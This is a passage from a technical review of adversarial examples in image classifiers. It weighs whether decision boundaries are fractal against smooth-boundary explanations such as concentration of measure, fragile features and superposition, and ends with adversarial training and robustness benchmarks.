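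It is also unclear from the older work which way the boundary bends. Fawzi and colleagues describe the average curvature near unaltered images as negative in their text, but their table lists it as positive for 94% to 97% of boundary points. Paiton and colleagues report mostly negative averages for ordinary networks.

A boundary can be flat in most directions and still be fractal, because the folds could all run in one direction. For example, if the continuous curve of dimension 1.63 from "How repeated maps produce fractal basin boundaries" extended unchanged through 3,070 more dimensions, the resulting surface would be perfectly flat in those directions and fractal in the remaining one.

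### Connected regions

A class could occupy one large region or thousands of separate pockets. Fawzi and colleagues tested this with CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, by searching for paths between pairs of images that the network labelled the same. They first tried a straight line. If it left the class, they moved its midpoint back into the class by the shortest perturbation they could find, then repeated this for each half.

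They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings and found a path every time:

- Both images were ordinary photographs.
- One was a photograph, and the other was an adversarial example made from a photograph with a different label.
- One was a photograph, and the other was random static that they had perturbed to get the same label.

The second result is further evidence that mislabeled images do not lie in isolated pockets. An image that the network mislabels "puma" appears to lie in the same connected region as real photographs of pumas.

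These regions are not convex. About 80% of straight lines between two photographs with the same label stayed inside the class, but blends of five or more photographs usually fell outside it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of straight lines between correctly labelled test images of ships stayed in the "ship" class, and that a path of one or more straight lines within the class connected every pair.

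Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest why such long lines stay in one class when the boundary is so close to each end. The difference between two photographs has only about 10% of its length in the 200 strongly curved directions, less than random noise does. A line between photographs therefore mostly avoids the directions in which the network is most sensitive.

Connected regions can have a fractal boundary. For example, the curve of dimension 1.63 separates the plane into two connected parts. However, the slope-5 pattern would divide image space into separate slabs, and no path could connect two slabs of the same class without crossing another class. Fawzi and colleagues checked their paths only at sampled points, so they could have missed a very thin slice of another class. They would be unlikely to have missed a dense stack of slabs, because many sampled points would have had the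 wrong label.

### The volume near the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues estimated how much of the input space lies within a distance ε of the boundary, which is the quantity f(ε). They picked 100,000 random points in a region and used Goodfellow's one-step attack to test whether a change of L-infinity size ε could alter each point's label. They did this for three kinds of region:

- the whole space of possible images,
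- small cubes around training images,
- small cubes around points where a line between two training images of different classes crosses the boundary.

They were mainly interested in how well networks perform on new images. The convolutional networks that did best tended to have close to the smallest volume around the training images.

The distances were very small. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, ε ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0025 across regions, less than one brightness step. For a randomly oriented flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, these values correspond to L2 distances of about 0.02 to 0.11.

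Burfitt and colleagues also varied ε for ten networks trained on MNIST. Around the training images, the volume grew faster than linearly at larger ε, which they attribute to curvature. In the other two regions, growth slowed slightly at larger ε, and they suggest this happened because the attack missed more of the boundary at greater distances. A fractal boundary would also slow the growth, since ε^α grows more slowly as ε increases when α is below 1.

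They did not fit an exponent, and their plots can't substitute for a fit. They chose values of ε at which each curve was approximately straight, but any smooth curve, including ε^0.3, looks straight over a narrow enough range. A straight stretch shows that α is 1 only if the line, extended backward, passes through zero. Their theory also assumes the boundary is smooth or made of flat pieces, so it isn't evidence that the boundary is smooth.

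### The claim that boundaries are "highly fractured"

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network’s Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, describe a very different, "highly fractured" boundary. They argue that a network's boundary runs around every image instead of along the border between classes, with small cracks near each image where the network assigns the wrong label.

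Researchers trained ten copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, changing only the random starting weights. They then attacked the first copy with many perturbed versions of one image, a handwritten 1, and kept those it assigned to the same wrong class. For each pixel the attack had changed, they recorded the range of its values. The pixels with the widest ranges defined a box, from which they drew 1,000 new images.

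The ten networks often disagreed about the images in a box:

| Attack used to build the box | Pixels in the box | Errors by the attacked network | Errors by the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow's one-step attack | 375 | 91.5% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 150 | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| Pointwise attack, which sets pixels to black or white | 35 | 80.9% | 48% to 97.4% |

An experiment with five copies of a CIFAR-10 network and a picture of an airplane produced similar disagreements. Shu and colleagues conjecture that the cracks have fewer dimensions than image space, that they have zero probability, and that the network's function is discontinuous at their edges.

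The experiments do not support these conjectures. The boxes have fewer dimensions only because Shu and colleagues held all the other pixels fixed. These networks have continuous scores, so their regions of wrong labels have positive volume, apart from exact ties. The label changes abruptly at the edge of a region, as it does at every decision boundary, including a flat one.

In the first row of the table, more than nine in ten random images from a 375-dimensional box get the wrong label, which suggests that the box lies mostly inside a solid region of errors rather than a crack. That fits the large, continuous regions that Paiton and colleagues found. The disagreements show that each of the ten networks has a different boundary, but combining the boundaries into one picture makes a single network's boundary look more broken up than it is.

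The reported distances are also hard to interpret. For pixel values between 0 and 1, two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart in L2 distance, and two CIFAR-10 images at most about 55. Shu and colleagues report average distances of up to 38.8 for attacks on the MNIST digit and 256 for the attack on the airplane. These distances must be on a different scale, so we can't compare them with the margins that Paiton and colleagues measured.

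### How stable labels are under noise

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured how much random noise an image can take before its label becomes unstable. They define its persistence as the largest standard deviation of the noise, per pixel value, at which at least 70% of noisy copies still get the original label. Adversarial examples had much lower persistence than unaltered images in all but the simplest networks:

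| Network | Images | Persistence of unaltered images | Persistence of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| Convolutional network with 512 channels | MNIST digits | 0.793 | 0.093 |

A boundary of any shape could produce some of this difference, because many attacks stop soon after they cross it. If the boundary were flat, the persistence of a point on either side would be about 1.9 times its distance from the boundary, so an adversarial example just past the boundary would have very low persistence.

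The stronger evidence comes from following an image along a straight line to its adversarial version. Bell and colleagues found that persistence drops suddenly where the line crosses the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall gradually to zero at the crossing and rise again in the same way on the other side. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class, so that most noisy copies of the image at the crossing would still get the original label.

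These results do not show that the boundary is fractured. Persistence also cannot detect thin cracks, because up to 30% of noisy copies may change label without affecting the measurement. Bell and colleagues chose this definition partly to keep rare exceptions from dominating the result.

They also examined the boundary at a much finer scale. They scattered 5,000 points around a boundary point, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ per pixel value, and found the boundary near each one. They used these crossings to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, to a precision of about 0.003. A boundary that was still rough at this scale would not have a well-defined perpendicular, so the measurement suggests that any folds are larger than this.

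He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, also found that the surroundings of adversarial examples differ from those of unaltered images, both in the distances to the boundary and in the neighbouring classes. Paiton and colleagues criticise the method because it clipped pixel values to the allowed range, which changes the direction of a perturbation. When they repeated this step on 100 MNIST images, no two directions stayed exactly at right angles. The search may therefore have covered the surroundings unevenly, but this alone doesn't explain why the two kinds of image differed.

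### What these methods could miss

A binary search starts with one point on each side of the boundary, checks the label at the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. It always finds a crossing, but not necessarily the closest one, and it does not show how many others there are.

In the stacked slope-5 network from the previous section, the search can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose it starts at 0.3 and its other endpoint is 0.68, which is in the other class. The midpoint, 0.49, has the same label as 0.3, so the search moves right and settles near 0.6. But the crossings nearest to 0.3 are close to 0.2 and 0.4, so the measured distance is three times the true one. If the network has ten layers, the search finds only one of its 19,683 crossings.

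If the boundary were folded in this way, searches along different rays would usually end at different folds, so the distances would jump from one direction to the next. The distances that Paiton and colleagues found around one image varied by less than 8%, which is hard to reconcile with folds spread over a wide range of distances. But the distances would still look smooth if all the folds lay within a thin layer.

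Curvature measurements miss other features of a boundary. When the stacked slope-5 network processes an image's average brightness, its 59,049 boundary sheets are all flat, so measuring their curvature would give the same result as for a single flat sheet. More generally, a boundary made of flat pieces bends only where the pieces meet, and the curvature formulas don't apply there. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by using ELU, a smoother activation function than ReLU, so their curvature results don't come from ReLU networks.

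Checking the labels at many closely spaced points along each ray would reveal some of the missing folds. For a ReLU network, one could find every crossing exactly, because the scores along a straight line change at a constant rate between the points where a unit switches on or off. Comparing the top two scores on each stretch is therefore enough.

Most of the evidence also comes from images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. The ImageNet results above rely on CaffeNet, AlexNet and VGG16, all old designs. Paiton and colleagues measured only one training run of each CIFAR-10 network.

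### Measuring the slope over several factors of ten

The studies above describe the boundary at particular distances, but they do not establish how f(ε) shrinks as ε becomes very small. Measuring this is the most direct test of whether the boundary is fractal, since the slope of ln f against ln ε is the uncertainty exponent α.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) measures a related quantity, the accuracy a network loses as the attack size ε grows. For correctly labelled images, this is the share whose label the attack can change. The share grew in proportion to ε^B, with B between 0.9 and 1.3, for both Goodfellow's one-step attack and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps. The result held for a wide range of networks, including some that might be expected to have especially convoluted boundaries because they were trained on MNIST digits with randomly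 shuffled labels.

The margins from Paiton and colleagues agree with this. For the adversarially trained network, 5 images had a boundary within 0.1 and 28 within 0.5, which gives a slope of about 1.07. But these two distances differ by only a factor of five, and the count at the shorter distance is just five images.

A smooth boundary would produce exponents near 1 if the margins of the images varied widely and some were close to zero. If images were spread evenly among folds like those of the slope-5 map, B would be about 0.3. Exponents near 1 are therefore evidence against strong folding around photographs, but they don't measure the boundary's dimension, because photographs might all sit in the wider gaps between folds. The exponent also depends on the attack. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely class gave values of 1.8 to 2.5.

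In *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure*, Alexiev (2020) tried to estimate the fractal dimension of boundaries directly, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The method counts the pairs of differently labelled images that lie within a distance r of each other and measures how fast the count grows with r. Alexiev used the result to predict how well networks perform on new images, but reports no dimensions and suspects that the measure varies a lot from batch to batch.

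The method also works at too large a scale for adversarial examples, because it relies on distances between whole images. According to Burfitt and colleagues, the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.22 apart in L-infinity distance, or about 56 brightness steps.

A better test would use evenly spread points instead of photographs. Sampling them from a ball around an image would work poorly, because a random step in 3,072 dimensions hardly moves in any given direction, so nearly all the points would be about as far from the boundary as the image itself.

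A flat two-dimensional slice through the image would work better, such as one containing two of the directions found by Paiton and colleagues. There, researchers could use the three-point comparison from the study of basins of attraction, which avoids the errors of an attack. Most slices give the same exponent as the full space, but slices that follow an attack might be unusual, so the test should also include randomly oriented slices through boundary points.

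Values of ε from 0.1 down to 0.0001 would cover three factors of ten. The competing explanations predict different slopes:

| Boundary | Slope of ln f against ln ε |
|---|---|
| Smooth, however long | 1 once ε is small |
| Fractal at every scale | The same value below 1 throughout, such as 0.317 for the slope-5 map |
| Folded down to a cut-off scale | Below 1 above the cut-off, then 1 below it |
| Riddled, or nearly so | Close to 0 |

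The predicted numbers differ enough that a rough measurement could distinguish them. If 10% of a million sampled points are uncertain at ε = 0.1, then at ε = 0.0001 about 100 points would still be uncertain for a smooth boundary, compared with about 11,000 for a boundary with the exponent of the slope-5 map.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to another boundary in machine learning. This boundary separates the starting points that lead gradient descent, the standard training method, to a solution from those that do not. The paper estimates a dimension of 1.249 for a two-dimensional projection of the boundary, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.751.

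For image networks, the calculation should use 64-bit numbers so that rounding doesn't blur the boundary at the smallest distances. It should also include two classifiers with known slopes, the flat brightness classifier (1) and the stacked slope-5 network (0.317). If the method didn't give slopes close to these values, its results for trained networks would not be reliable.

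## How smooth boundaries can lie close to almost every image

Most CIFAR-10 images have a decision boundary within an L2 distance of 0.25, yet measurements of trained networks show few signs of fine folding. Several explanations for these small margins don't require folding, and more than one can be true at once. One might explain why a flat boundary passes so close to an image, and another why different networks place it there.

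### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose the lead of one class over another is a linear function of the image. The lead then changes at a constant rate along one direction and stays the same along every direction perpendicular to it, so the boundary between the two classes is flat. An attacker can step entirely along the direction that changes the lead. A random step of the same length spreads its squared length over N perpendicular directions, so it typically moves only 1/√N as far along any one of them, or about 1/55 as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

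Goodfellow and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2014. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 pixel values in a 32×32 color image by 0.01, in whichever direction does more damage, the effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

By the same arithmetic, most random images lie close to a flat boundary. The average of the 3,072 values in random static typically differs from the brightness classifier's threshold of 0.5 by about 0.005, which puts the image at an L2 distance of 0.29 from the boundary. That distance is the same for images of any size, but the distance between two static images grows with √N and is about 22.6 at this size.

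Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn this geometry into a testable formula. Add Gaussian noise to a correctly labelled image, so that each pixel value shifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies get a wrong label and the boundary is flat, the margin is

r(x) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away. A typical noise pattern has length σ√N, or 55σ.

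With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image, while the noisy copies are about 5.54 away. In three dimensions, the noisy copies would be only about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million would only about double the distance to the nearest error, to 4.75σ, or 0.475.

Ford and colleagues tested this formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with larger distances than predicted.

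The fit is looser for single images. At σ = 0.08, noise turned a photograph of a panda into a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a poodle boundary 0.246 away. The attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong class, "indri", only 0.024 away.

For a given probability μ that noise causes an error, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is greatest when the errors fill one side of a flat surface. A folded error set with the same error rate would be closer. Ford and colleagues estimated this distance from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that it was close to the maximum for five networks. Folds could therefore be bringing errors only slightly closer, unless the attack used to find errors missed nearby folds and overestimated the distances.

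The formula takes the error rate on noisy images as given and doesn't explain why networks make those errors. Training on noisy images doesn't remove them. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

The relationship also has exceptions. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but was 78.2% accurate in noise with σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network was 96.9% accurate. The two-class networks of Sutton and colleagues changed labels under large noise much more often than they would with a flat boundary at the attack's distance. Paiton and colleagues found a boundary close to each image in dozens of perpendicular directions, which a single flat surface can't explain.

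### Concentration of measure

In many dimensions, a small set of errors can be close to almost every point, which is called concentration of measure. On the surface of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface has its edge about 0.04 above the equator. If we extend the cap by 0.084 in every direction, it covers 99%. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, any other set of the same size expands at least as quickly. A classifier that mislabelled 1% of the surface would therefore have an error within 0.084 of at least 99% of points, wherever those errors were.

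Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the more flexible assumption that images come from a generator, a function that turns d random numbers into a picture. The numbers are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, meaning that changing its input by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most some amount L.

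Any classifier of the pictures also divides the generator's input space into classes. If no class takes up more than half of that space, the share of pictures whose label can change within a distance η is at least

1 − 1.25·e^(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof expands the set of all inputs outside one class by η/L. This set has a probability of at least one half, so the isoperimetric inequality implies that the expansion covers most of the class. The theorem holds for every classifier, and the best case is again a flat boundary, now in the generator's input space.

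Suppose L is 1 and a typical picture has length √d. A perturbation of length 2L is then 20% of the picture's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues applied their bound to CIFAR-10 using a generator with 100 inputs. The table gives the perturbation size, as a fraction of typical image length, at which a quarter of the images can change label.

| Allowed perturbations | Upper limit for any classifier | Ordinary Wide ResNet | Adversarially trained Wide ResNet |
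|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that lead to another picture from the generator | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Any | 0.10 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary network's margins are about one five-hundredth of the limit. Concentration explains why no classifier could have very large margins on such data, but not why this network's margins are so far below the limit.

The two rows also differ by a factor of about 30 for the ordinary network. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a classifier can avoid a gap this large by first replacing each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. Its margin against arbitrary perturbations is then at least half its margin against perturbations that result in another of the generator's pictures. Most of the ordinary network's weakness therefore comes from how it labels inputs that don't look like the data.

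Whether such theorems apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a result under which even perfect classifiers have adversarial examples if the images are spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values with a bounded density. According to the same paper, classes can be free of adversarial examples only if the volume they occupy shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Photographs may well meet this condition, since random pixel values almost never look like a photograph.

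The bound of Fawzi and colleagues also applies to human vision, so if small perturbations really don't fool people, a smooth generator with very many inputs cannot be an accurate model of natural images. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that concentration probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

A boundary with many flat pieces can be much closer to most points than the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues divide the generator's input space into unit cubes and colour them like a checkerboard. If the space has 100 dimensions, at least 63% of points are within 0.01 of the other colour. If one flat surface divided the same space in half, only 0.8% would be. The checkerboard has no detail smaller than its cubes, so its uncertainty exponent α is 1, like that of any smooth boundary. However, cubes of the same colour touch only at edges and corners, whereas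 measurements of image networks suggest that classes form large connected regions.

### Why a few pixels can reach any class

Concentration explains why some wrong class is close to an image, but Shamir and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the class. Their explanation uses L0 distance, the number of input values that change.

The construction begins with 20 flat surfaces, which can divide a space of many dimensions into 2²⁰ cells, or just over a million. A point's cell depends on which side of each surface it is on. If the point moves far enough in one direction, the direction alone determines which side of each surface it ends up on, and therefore its final cell.

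Suppose we may change only two of the point's coordinates. Moving in every direction within one pair of coordinates leads to 40 patterns. With 250 coordinates there are 31,125 pairs, enough to reach most of the million patterns if the pairs' patterns overlap little. In experiments with random surfaces, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns, and the share rose quickly towards 100% as the number of coordinates grew. Twenty flat surfaces are therefore enough to make a million cells nearly all neighbours of one another in L0 distance.

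For a ReLU network with m classes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Choose m input values and keep all the others fixed. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the m scores are a linear function of these m values.
2. If the equations have a unique solution, the attacker can change the scores in any desired direction by adjusting the chosen values.
3. Take any image of the target class and draw a straight line to it from the original image. The scores along this line form a path from the original scores to the target scores.
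4. Follow that path by changing only the m chosen values, and solve new equations whenever a unit switches.

At the end, the network gives the altered image exactly the same scores as the target image. The attacker may have changed each value thousands of times, but L0 distance counts each changed value only once.

The method can get stuck when crossing a switch reverses the required direction. Changing one more input value usually gets around this, so Shamir and colleagues predict that m + 1 changes are enough. They tested this on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Although many runs of the method failed, they turned a handwritten 7 into each of the nine other digits by changing the same 11 of its 784 pixels. They found no examples with ten pixels.

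This comes closest to explaining their remark that the classes seem intertwined "in a fractal-like way". Even when a network's boundaries consist of finitely many flat pieces, changing a few pixels can be enough to move any image into any other class. The explanation also predicts that the number of pixels required depends on the number of classes and hardly at all on the network's depth. There would be no reason to expect this if the boundaries were fractal.

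However, pixel values in the theory can be any real numbers, no matter how large. For example, an attacker can change the brightness classifier's label for the all-black image from "dark" to "bright" by setting one pixel value to 1,537. If values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker has to change at least 1,537 of them.

The argument also doesn't carry over to L2 distance, because that depends on how much each value changes. It therefore cannot explain attacks that change every pixel slightly, including the one that caused an image of a tabby cat to be classified as guacamole. Shamir and colleagues leave open whether a similar argument exists for L2. Their theory also doesn't rule out that the method could take infinitely many steps without reaching its target.

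### Class regions that spread in nearly every direction

A more recent explanation concerns the size of the class regions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" includes photographs of cats and a vast number of images that people would call noise.

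To sample the set, they start with random static and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the network's confidence in the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop when confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The first is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the ratio is

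(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The first method gives 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if the variation is equal in every direction of CIFAR-10 space. The second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional set these distances are almost equal. With a limited number of samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results are lower bounds.

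| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident inputs of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident inputs of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

On ImageNet, photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 20, while the inputs that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies confidently have one above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the ratio was above 135,000 both for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters.

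They use a simple model to explain why a high-dimensional region should be close to most images. Suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid that extends in d directions and is completely flat in the other N − d. A random image typically misses the ellipsoid in each flat direction, and these misses together add (N − d)/6 to the squared distance. That is about 510 when d is 10 but 2 when d is 3,060. The squared distance is larger still if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image along its own d directions. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to 3,072.

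A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, far more than the margins of roughly 0.1 around CIFAR-10 images. The model therefore shows why the distance to the boundary should fall as dimension rises, but doesn't predict how large that distance is.

Across 18 networks, higher accuracy under attack went with a lower participation ratio and a longer path from random static to the network's class regions, as predicted. Paths from photographs were slightly shorter. The samples usually looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, a few classes with participation ratios of about 80 to 140 produced recognisable dogs, horses and deer.

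The sampling method makes part of this correlation hard to avoid. Random static varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is already close to 3,072. If a small adjustment reaches 90% confidence, the samples are still mostly static and their ratio stays high. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore mainly reflect how close the class region is to the starting points, which is what the ratio is meant to explain.

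A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that a region is close to every image. The "bright" region of the brightness classifier takes up half the cube and extends in every direction, but the all-black image is 27.7 away from it. Ten classes also can't each fill most of image space, because no input can be classified with more than 90% confidence as two classes at once.

This dimension is separate from the boundary dimension D in the fractal explanation. Any region with nonzero volume has N dimensions in the usual sense, whether its boundary is smooth or fractal. The smooth-boundary explanation links robustness to the spread of a class region, a link that the fractal explanation does not predict.

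### Features that are predictive but fragile

One reason a network might put a boundary so close to real photographs may be that doing so improves accuracy. Suppose images of cats and dogs differ by an average of 0.1 along some direction in image space, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.02 along it. A flat boundary halfway between them would label about 99.4% of the images correctly, but a typical image would be only 0.05 from the boundary.

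*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on many such patterns. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an attacker changes each image to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A feature that passes only the first test is useful but non-robust.

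In their main experiment, they chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. Almost every label in the resulting dataset looked wrong to a person. They then trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
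|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the visible content was misleading because every picture of a given animal or vehicle carried the same wrong label. The networks could do well on normal images only by learning from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

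This would explain why attacks often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so changing those features affects them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

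A fractal boundary does not explain either result. Two networks could both have fractal boundaries with completely different fine details. The concentration theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does imply that two accurate classifiers share some perturbations, but only at the large sizes the theorem covers.

Some adversarial examples don't depend on fragile features and need another explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer between networks and from which new networks can't learn to classify normal images.

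Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile, or non-robust, features are. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that don't need labels. They compared each network's accuracy with the same method's accuracy on normal images. In the worst case among the four methods, robust CIFAR-10 features kept 79% of that accuracy and non-robust features kept 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 67% and 13%. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods.

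Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This weakens the idea that such features are general properties of images, but they could still explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained in the same way. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust and robust features are related, so perturbations that look like noise may be more connected to visible features than they seem.

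### Features that interfere with one another

Fragility may also come from how a network stores its features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the apparent strength of others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with artificial tasks in which they could calculate the true class of every perturbed input. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (identical directions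 have a similarity of 1).

Their toy networks also show one way attacks can transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated in the training data, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

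The effect was weaker in image classifiers whose last hidden layer had more dimensions. In CIFAR-10 networks with two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effect on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not its only cause.

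In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing superposition in toy models changes robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to fragile features. In a toy model with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at each of the four settings tested. At two of those settings, ordinary training kept all 100. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the model's task was to reproduce its input. Dropping the weak features therefore added very little to its error, which may not be true of an image classifier.

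### Predictions that separate the explanations

A fractal boundary is compatible with many of these observations, but it doesn't predict them.

| Observation | Explanation that predicts it |
|---|---|
| Margins are about 2.33 times the noise level that causes 1% errors | A nearly flat boundary |
| Eleven pixels are enough to reach any of ten digits, while attempts with ten pixels failed | Piecewise linear scores and L0 distance |
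| Networks with less widely spread class regions are more robust | Exponential misalignment |
| Networks learn real classes from adversarial images with apparently wrong labels | Fragile features |
| Attacks transfer between separately trained networks | Fragile features, or similar patterns of superposition |

The table omits concentration of measure because its main prediction is an upper limit on margins. Measured margins are well below that limit, but a fractal boundary could also produce margins that small.

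Only a fractal boundary has an uncertainty exponent α that stays below 1 at very small distances. The Wada property also implies that an image is equally far from all nine wrong classes, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the boundary were smooth.

The transfer of attacks between networks could also help distinguish the explanations. If attacks exploit fragile features that two networks share, small errors in the perturbation should hardly matter, because the features change gradually. If attacks depend on fine folds in the boundary, a slight change to the perturbation should often restore the correct label, and an attack would transfer only if the second network reproduced the folds almost exactly.

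## The margins that training and certificates provide

Fractal boundaries do not rule out robust margins. Researchers have built image classifiers to keep the boundary a useful distance from the images. Adversarial training enlarges the margins measured with attacks, while certified methods prove a margin for each image.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss L, a measure of error, on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss within a distance ε of it:

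min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with correct labels y, f_θ is the network, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, everywhere within ε of an input, the correct class always has more than half of the probability there, so the margin is at least ε.

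Nobody can compute that highest loss exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to estimate it. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a random perturbation and take ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then trims any total change above 8/255 back to that limit. This makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack can miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the margin is large.

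### Accuracy under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly both before and after an attack of a given size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives some of the best results, with "clean" meaning accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Dataset and attack size | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
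|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-82-12 with noise and filtering | 90.12% | 73.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first network is by Bartoldson and colleagues, and the second is from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The MeanSparse results come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained networks.

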